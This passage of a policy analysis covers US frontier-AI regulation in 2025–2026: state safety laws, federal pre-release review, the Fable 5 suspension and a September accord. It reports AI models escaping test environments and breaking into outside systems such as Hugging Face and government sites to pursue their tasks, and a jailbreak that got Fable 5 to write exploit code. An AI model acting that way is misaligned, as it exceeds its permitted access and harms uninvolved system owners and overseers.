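Those protections apply to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous internal reports and give monthly updates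 to anyone who reports through it.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised SB 53's narrow eligibility rules for whistleblowers. A software engineer outside the safety team, for example, may be the person most likely to notice that a new model is helping users with pathogens. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a breach of SB 53, but SB 53's own protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule does not cover her.

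Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. The smallest company that counts as large would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a single violation. A developer that stood to lose $50 million by delaying a launch would not delay it because of the fine alone, though a public finding that it had misled people about its safety work could cost it much more. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

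### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither the White House commitments nor Biden's order had placed such a direct legal limit on release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection has some merit, since a company cannot easily tell in advance what a court will consider an unreasonable risk. But the rewrite deleted the limit on release instead of defining it. Transformer's *New York’s governor is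 trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reported that the rewrite also removed a provision on companies that use large models to train smaller ones with similar abilities. Its sources said legislators had included the provision to cover companies like DeepSeek.

Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates Hochul's signature on the final version to 27 March 2026. Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's thresholds and most of its definitions. The main differences lie elsewhere:

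| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or one the developer chooses | Quarterly, or one the state accepts |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
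| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | No special protection |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The original New York penalties were $10 million and $30 million. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This registration requirement resembles licensing a little, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law gives officials no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous.

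New York's more important innovation is a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York can therefore strengthen some of the current duties without passing another law.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act contained employee protections, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The final text omits them, but this matters less because the state's general whistleblower law, widened in 2021, protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021). The engineer whom SB 53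 leaves out would therefore probably have more protection in New York.

### Enforcement so far and the first test of the definitions

California's attorney general does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far. In February 2026, The Midas Project, which had graded the Seoul frameworks, made the first public accusation of a violation. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The duty to comply is much weaker if a company may resolve the ambiguities in its own framework.

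A more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called that a mistake. Legislators had feared something close to this when they wrote about models evading control, but a break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion falls below most of the law's thresholds. New York defines an incident the same way, so its shorter deadline would not have helped.

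OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quoted the company as wanting SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".

New York cannot yet penalise anyone under the RAISE Act, but the state has begun preparing to enforce it. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates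 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### The campaign against state laws

The Action Plan had already recommended withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules, though it added that the federal government should not interfere with prudent ones. Congress was less willing to restrict the states, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

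Trump then acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he accused Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and set out several ways to pressure states.

The order required the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal rules, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most onerous state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information.

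States with laws on that list could lose whatever remained of their money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme after paying for the networks. Other agencies were to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws while the grant lasted. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones.

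None of this cancels a state law. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, requires a statute or a valid rule made under one. The task force's argument about interstate commerce looks weak, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The free speech argument is more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. A court might treat a safety framework the same way, or as ordinary information about a product's hazards.

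The funding threat also has a legal problem, because conditions on federal grants need a basis in statute and Congress did not make broadband money depend on AI policy. But the threat can deter states even if it never reaches court, since a governor considering a new AI bill has to weigh the possible loss of a grant against benefits that voters may never notice.

In March 2026 the White House published the National Policy Framework, a set of recommendations to Congress that the December order had called for. It proposed that Congress preempt state laws that unduly burden AI, and stop states from regulating how developers build their models or punishing developers for crimes that other people commit using those models. It would leave states free to protect children and to decide how their own agencies use AI. It also advised against creating a federal AI regulator.

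The Justice Department's first major court action concerned Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires companies to take reasonable care that systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending do not discriminate. Trump had singled out the law in the December order, claiming that it might force models to give false answers. In spring 2026 the department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against the law, arguing that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A ruling on that ground would have little bearing on SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination.

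### One national standard or the only binding rules

Supporters of a single national standard argue that because a developer offers the same model in every state, the strictest state in effect sets the rules for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 11% of them, according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. A large company can hire lawyers to keep track of them all, but a start-up may not be able to.

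The patchwork of frontier safety laws is much smaller than those figures suggest, because many of the bills concerned other matters, such as fake images and consumer protection. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier laws, the third being Illinois, whose law starts in 2027. The institute, a conservative-leaning research group, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Wiley describes the RAISE Act as another unique state standard, and the states' reporting deadlines do differ (72 hours and 15 days). But a company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines, and it can use much the same framework in each.

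Both laws also let the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if it is at least equivalent. No such standard existed when Trump signed the December order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government was opposing state frontier laws even as a consensus on publishing safety frameworks emerged in the states and abroad.

If Congress first adopted a national duty to publish frameworks and report incidents, replacing the state laws would reduce safety only slightly and save some effort. The March framework proposed to preempt state rules on AI development without an equivalent duty for developers. That would remove the only American laws that require a company to follow its own safety framework, and the differences between state laws that it would avoid are mostly minor.

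Supporters of the state laws have to accept that transparency is a modest achievement. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while nobody yet knows which stricter rules would work. They also conclude that California must get fuller information on serious incidents and build its capacity to evaluate models. Until it does, the state will have to trust much of what companies report.

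### Who held the six safety tasks in March 2026

In March 2026, developers still held primary responsibility for AI safety. SB 53 gave California some ways to check how they carried it out, and New York's law was nine months from taking effect.

| Safety task | Who held it | What SB 53 required |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each developer | A published framework that the company must follow, with no common limit on danger |
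| Testing | Each developer, with voluntary tests by CAISI | A published summary of risk assessments, with no set tests |
| Deciding on release | Each developer | A report at or before release, but no approval |
| Monitoring after release | Each developer | Nothing beyond reporting the incidents it discovers |
| Responding to incidents | Each developer | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk, but no duty to repair or withdraw a model |
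| Paying for harm | Whoever bore the loss, unless a court, contract or insurer shifted it | Fines for breaking the law, but no compensation for victims |

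## Government review of new models before release, April to October 2026

In March 2026, the Trump administration advised Congress against creating a federal AI regulator. In June, President Trump invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers. The review scheme was formally voluntary, but critics soon argued that no sensible developer could refuse to take part.

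### How Claude Mythos changed federal policy

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected firms, including Apple, Google and the security company CrowdStrike, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, some unauthorised users reportedly gained access to it.

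Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called finance leaders together to discuss the danger to banks. One fear was an outage that would stop banks from sending money (Mueller, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, 2026). The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On 17 April, Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although the government was fighting his company in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk (Axios, *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026).

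In 2025 the administration had weighed the burden of rules against mostly future dangers. Mythos posed a specific threat to a specific industry. It also showed how much depended on one company's judgement, since no federal law would have stopped a less careful developer from selling the same model.

The White House soon tried to influence that judgement. It opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials also quarrelled over who should run the response. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

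### The order Trump refused to sign in May

By late May the White House had a seven-page draft order and had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on the 21st. Much of the draft concerned the government's own networks. It also invited developers to give officials access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. PPC Land (2026) noted that the draft already contained a clause ruling out mandatory licensing.

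Trump called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. He told reporters he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He also thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Trump's adviser David Sacks had spoken to him since the previous evening. One source said Sacks "hated" the order.

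Some people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend. That may have contributed, but Trump's account and the later cut to the review period suggest that the objections mattered more.

The 90-day window would have been a substantial burden. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) cited a recent period in which developers released six models in three months. If releases continued at that rate and each review took the full 90 days, government testers would be reviewing about six models at any time, compared with two under a 30-day window. Critics also asked why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws that other agencies usually handle, and whether a developer could still show its model to allied governments' testers during an American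 review.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that early access has drawbacks but thought the draft was about as modest as a federal intervention could be. They warned that without it the government would still intervene, but through back channels and case by case. Days before the ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged him to make testing mandatory.

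Wiles, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order within two weeks. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that models were only becoming more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Aides cut the window to 30 days and changed little else. Trump approved the new version on 1 June and signed it the next day.

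### How the review is meant to work

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. The Defense Department was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, and Homeland Security through its cyber-defence arm, CISA. The order's full text is in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

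The review applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold. The agencies measure those abilities with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials, and the law firm Ropes & Gray expects the director to make the final decision on each model as well. The public does not know the tests or the threshold.

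There is a good reason for some of this secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledged that an enemy who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can detect. But a developer may be unable to tell in advance whether its model will be covered, and nobody outside government can check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

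To see how the steps fit together, suppose a developer finishes a model called Kestrel on 1 September. The developer wants to give banks and power companies access from 15 October, so they can find flaws in their own software, and to release Kestrel to the public on 1 December.

1. The developer asks the government whether Kestrel is covered. It can decline to ask, and the order places no duty on it to reveal that Kestrel exists.

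2. The NSA runs its benchmark and decides that Kestrel is covered. The developer cannot change the result and may see only part of the assessment, because officials share assessments "as appropriate". But the decision creates no obligation. It only makes Kestrel eligible for the next two steps.

3. The developer gives officials access from 15 September, 30 days before the banks and power companies get the model. It can refuse, or offer five days, because 30 is a maximum. It can also bargain over confidentiality and the protection of its intellectual property.

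4. The developer and officials choose the early users together. Officials might want to include community banks and rural hospitals, which the order mentions elsewhere, while the developer might prefer its largest customers. The order has no rule for settling a disagreement, so the developer can walk away and choose its own partners.

5. The developer releases Kestrel on 1 December without needing anyone's approval. Even if officials had discovered in September that Kestrel could shut down a payment network, section 3 would give them no power to delay the release.

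The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to other trusted partners, which may come much earlier than its public release. Many news reports instead described the window as 30 days before public release. Under the order, officials would have Kestrel for 77 days before the public did, long enough to warn the operators of vulnerable systems. If a developer skipped the trusted partners and released a model to everyone at once, officials would have it for at most 30 days before the public did.

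Clause 3(c), which is meant to reassure developers, states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials later used a different law to restrict a model, its developer could not sue on the basis of clause 3(c), even if it had cooperated fully.

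### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its concerns to Bessent.

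Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export control letter of 12 June required a licence only for foreign nationals' access. Anthropic shut out American users as well because it could not tell the two groups apart. The Congressional Research Service later described the government's response as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier AI model", which differs slightly from the letter's terms.

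An unnamed senior official and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of the hours before the letter. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the official told Politico that the White House had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only when that failed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also said that the US government had taken part in thousands of hours of tests on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

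Lutnick's department defended the decision in Congress. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, testified in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk independently. When pressed, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing body. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the decision, though they would review an ordinary licence application, and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

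The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in the company's tests. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, and the government did not publicly disclose a specific threat. Officials had to act quickly on incomplete information about a widely used model, but they could have quickly checked whether Fable 5 added any danger by trying the same requests on older models.

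Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the evidence and the standard he had applied. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A software company sued on 23 June, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Neither Congress nor the courts ended the suspension.

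Private negotiation led the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The permission covered organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, 19 days after the shutdown.

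In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but rejected more harmless coding requests. It promised government testers expanded early access to models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help them. This was considerably more than developers are invited to offer under section 3.

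The two sides had not agreed on how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a measure of severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The measure would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability if weaker models can do the same work.

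The Atlantic Council analysis proposes limits on the government instead. Officials would have to publish their criteria, give Congress within 48 hours a written finding of broad and continuing harm, and present new evidence to renew any restriction after 30 days. The analysis concedes that the government might have restricted Fable 5 even under those rules, but Anthropic would at least have known what it had to disprove.

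### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI changed its plan to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. These details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group.

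The government's role in choosing the early users is less clear. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) said the government had vetted the partners, which implies that officials could have rejected some.

Both companies were dealing with officials before the formal review existed. The agencies reportedly finished the framework on or shortly after the 1 August deadline, but the administration declined to publish it. Conner called the framework the last action the order required. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its release. By then large companies had seen the rules but most open-source developers had not, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that knows the rules can plan its tests and launch dates around them,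 which gives it an advantage over competitors that have not seen them.

The order does not clearly explain why the administration withheld the framework. It requires a classified benchmark, but the framework covers terms including how a developer asks for a review and what happens to its confidential information. The government could have published those terms without revealing the tests, and put any sensitive passages in a classified annex.

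The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question had already troubled critics in May. If Britain's AI Security Institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", a developer that grants the full 30 days may have to delay the institute's testing.

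The secrecy also makes it hard to say who is taking part. The best-documented cases, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, date from before August. Leading developers also had separate testing agreements with CAISI. Days after Trump signed the order, however, the administration reportedly asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, which Hickok described as censorship. If the report is accurate, outsiders lost a source of test results just as a classified process was starting.

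### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

Conner argues that the administration has created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" because it decides, without a statute, which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. He considers the suspension of Anthropic's models an implicit threat to every other developer. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser with very different politics, agrees. He had co-written a proposal for voluntary review and had predicted that the order would create an involuntary system in practice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he said the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes had proved him right.

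The administration's main defence is the text of the order. A White House spokesperson told WIRED that the order reflected a "commonsense approach of collaborating with industry". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* agrees that clause 3(c) "slams the door" on a drug-style approval system for AI, but adds that a government benchmark is the foundation such a system would need. Just Security argues that the administration could not have created a permitting system without a statute authorising it, and that courts would quickly have blocked one.

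Comparing the order and the events of June and July with an ordinary licensing system helps to separate the two arguments.

| Feature of a licensing system | Executive Order 14409 | What happened in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may release without approval | Ruled out within section 3 | No general ban, but foreigners' access to two Anthropic models needed a licence |
| An agency can refuse | No | Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, and OpenAI delayed a launch at the government's request |
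| A standard for approval | A classified threshold for being covered, but no standard for being safe | None published |
| A penalty for releasing anyway | None | The possibility of export controls |
| A route of appeal | None | Private negotiation |

Conner overstates the conflict in calling the suspension a "stark contradiction" of clause 3(c). The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, so its wording left Lutnick free to act under a different law, as he did. Developers could still reasonably feel misled, because they had read a promise of voluntary review and the government shut off a competitor's product ten days later.

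Conner's claim about the threat has stronger support. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler, who heads the export control office, linked the voluntary scheme to a penalty in his reply. He said that any company ignoring the order's pathway now knows his office has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

A threat of this kind can work even if a court would eventually reject it. Suppose a 30-day review costs a developer $40 million in delayed sales, and a suspension like Anthropic's would cost it $600 million. It will accept the review when

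increase in the chance of suspension if it refuses × cost of suspension > cost of the review.

With these figures, refusing costs more than agreeing once it raises the chance of a suspension by about 7 percentage points. Winning in court a year later would not bring back the customers who had left. Just Security may well be right that judges would block a formal permit system, but Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Anthropic a week after the June lawsuit was filed.

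Even so, the threat is limited because export controls do not cover verified American users or most freely downloadable models. Anthropic's experience also gives other companies a reason to be wary of taking part, since cooperating before launch did not protect it. According to the Atlantic Council analysis, companies may stop sharing information if what they share can trigger enforcement.

"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what OpenAI and Anthropic experienced in early summer 2026. It is less convincing as a description of a lasting system, because it rests on two companies' experience over four weeks, and the rules that followed are secret. In one respect the episode was worse than licensing, since a licensed industry normally has a published standard and a right of appeal. Conner, one of the administration's sharpest critics, accepts that the government may sometimes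 need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Amodei, whose company lost most from the government's intervention, had asked for something similar before the letter arrived.

### Dangers that the order leaves out

The threshold for review is based only on cyber abilities, so the NSA could find that a model that is poor at hacking is not a covered frontier model, even if it helps amateurs grow a dangerous virus. Biden's 2023 order set a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data because a small specialised model could be dangerous, but Trump's order has no equivalent.

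The gap is narrower for large general-purpose models. A model that is excellent at writing and analysing software is often strong in other sciences too, so the most capable general-purpose models will probably pass the cyber threshold. Once a model is covered, section 3 does not restrict officials to cyber tests. They could also test whether it can help with weapons, if the developer's terms of access allow it. CAISI's voluntary work also deals with biological and chemical weapons, whether or not the NSA considers a model covered.

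Loss of control is harder to fit into this design. A cyber benchmark measures how well a model can break into a system when asked, not whether it will do so unasked or deceive the people overseeing it. Two models with the same score could behave very differently, and that summer several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. A developer could complete every step of the review without officials examining this behaviour.

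The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, towards protecting AI and other systems from attack. Hickok says the order also omits privacy and civil liberties, even though it gives an intelligence agency early access to models trained on data about ordinary people. Starting with hackers was sensible because they were the danger that had frightened the banks in April. But widening the benchmark would take another decision by the president, and the agencies would then need biologists and specialists in model behaviour as well as cybersecurity specialists.

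The Congressional Research Service warns that, even within cybersecurity, the review could miss models if developers decline to take part or the threshold is too narrow, and could miss risks if the period is too short. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes distributed. It could help a hospital or small bank that never gets access to a frontier model itself, but taking part is voluntary and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget.

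### Who held the six safety tasks under the order

| Safety task | Who held it | What changed between April and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each developer | The NSA gained the power to set a secret cyber threshold for review, but nobody set a common limit on danger |
| Testing | Each developer, with CAISI and the national security agencies where the developer agreed | An invitation to give officials up to 30 days' early access |
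| Deciding on release | Each developer in law | The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch and persuaded OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 |
| Monitoring after release | Each developer | Anthropic promised to report malicious activity |
| Responding to incidents | Each developer, although Commerce showed that it could cut off foreign users | A voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws |
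| Paying for harm | Whoever bore the loss, unless a court, contract or insurer shifted it | Nothing |

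## The September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies

The review that Trump set up in June 2026 depends on how well a model can hack. By September, models from four American developers had entered outside systems during tests, although nobody had asked them to attack a real target. On 29 September the leaders of six companies met Trump at the White House and signed an accord promising tighter controls over their own models but giving the government no new power over them.

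### The break-ins that came first

The best-known incident occurred while OpenAI was internally testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, set to refuse fewer requests than usual. The models broke into Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI concluded that the models were extremely focused on solving the test and had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

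More cases came out over the following weeks. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, mentions an earlier attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had also accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

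Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which a setup mistake had connected its models to the internet while they worked on what their instructions described as a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic put part of the blame on the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

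Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Google's case emerged in September, when *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that the company's model had entered three companies' systems.

These incidents exposed a weakness in almost everything the government had asked of developers until then. The 2023 commitments to test and report concerned models that a company was about to release, and the June order invites developers to show officials a finished model before others get it. At OpenAI the damage happened during testing, and one of the two models had not been released to the public, so a safeguard that began at release would have come too late. The owners of the outside systems bore the risk of these tests but had no say in how carefully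 the developers ran them.

The White House had already called in representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August to discuss the framework for government review. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) connected the talks to the run of incidents, while Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described them as an attempt to end confusion about the rules for frontier models. But the framework let each company decide how to conduct its own tests.

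### Calls to slow development

Some of these companies' leaders thought better controls would not be enough. In August, developers urged governments and companies to coordinate internationally on the pace of automated research, the use of AI to build better AI. They worried that capabilities might "outstrip control", as The Decoder's headline put it. If each model helps to build the next, new models may arrive faster and faster, while testers still need as much time for each one.

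Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes him as the loudest advocate of a slower pace. Hendrix said executives and developers at the companies were openly discussing what might go badly wrong next.

The difficulty is deciding who would set the pace, the question in Hendrix's title. No leading developer had offered to stop first. Competitors who agree to slow down also risk an antitrust suit. The Defense Production Act protects them only if the agreement has first been approved, and a signing ceremony does not obviously count as approval. A rival with a weaker model might also suspect the leaders' motives, because a general slowdown would help the leaders stay ahead.

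A government can limit one company's growth, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo. After the bank's staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve barred it in February 2018 from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had repaired its controls. The restriction lasted until June 2025. A similar rule for AI might stop a developer from training a larger model until it could show that its test environments were secure. The accord contains no such rule. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

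### One document, two names and six companies

News reports used two names for the same document the companies signed. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 that carried a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, gives the two names together as title and subtitle. Duball and Mascellino list the same six companies and the same four main points.

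Trump signed the accord too and published it on his social network, Truth Social. The companies' duties take up about one page of the two-page document, and the signatures are on the other.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. Some accounts, including TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, list Musk under SpaceX instead of xAI.

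Of the six companies, only xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies that made those commitments did not sign the accord. The most important are Amazon and Microsoft, which Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists among the 2023 signatories. Both train their own models and sell other developers' models through their cloud services. No Chinese or European developer signed, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are outside the accord.

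### Four layers of control

The accord sets out what companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" do, in Mascellino's summary. It therefore describes good practice for the whole industry, but only the six signatories have promised to follow it. They agreed to four things:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
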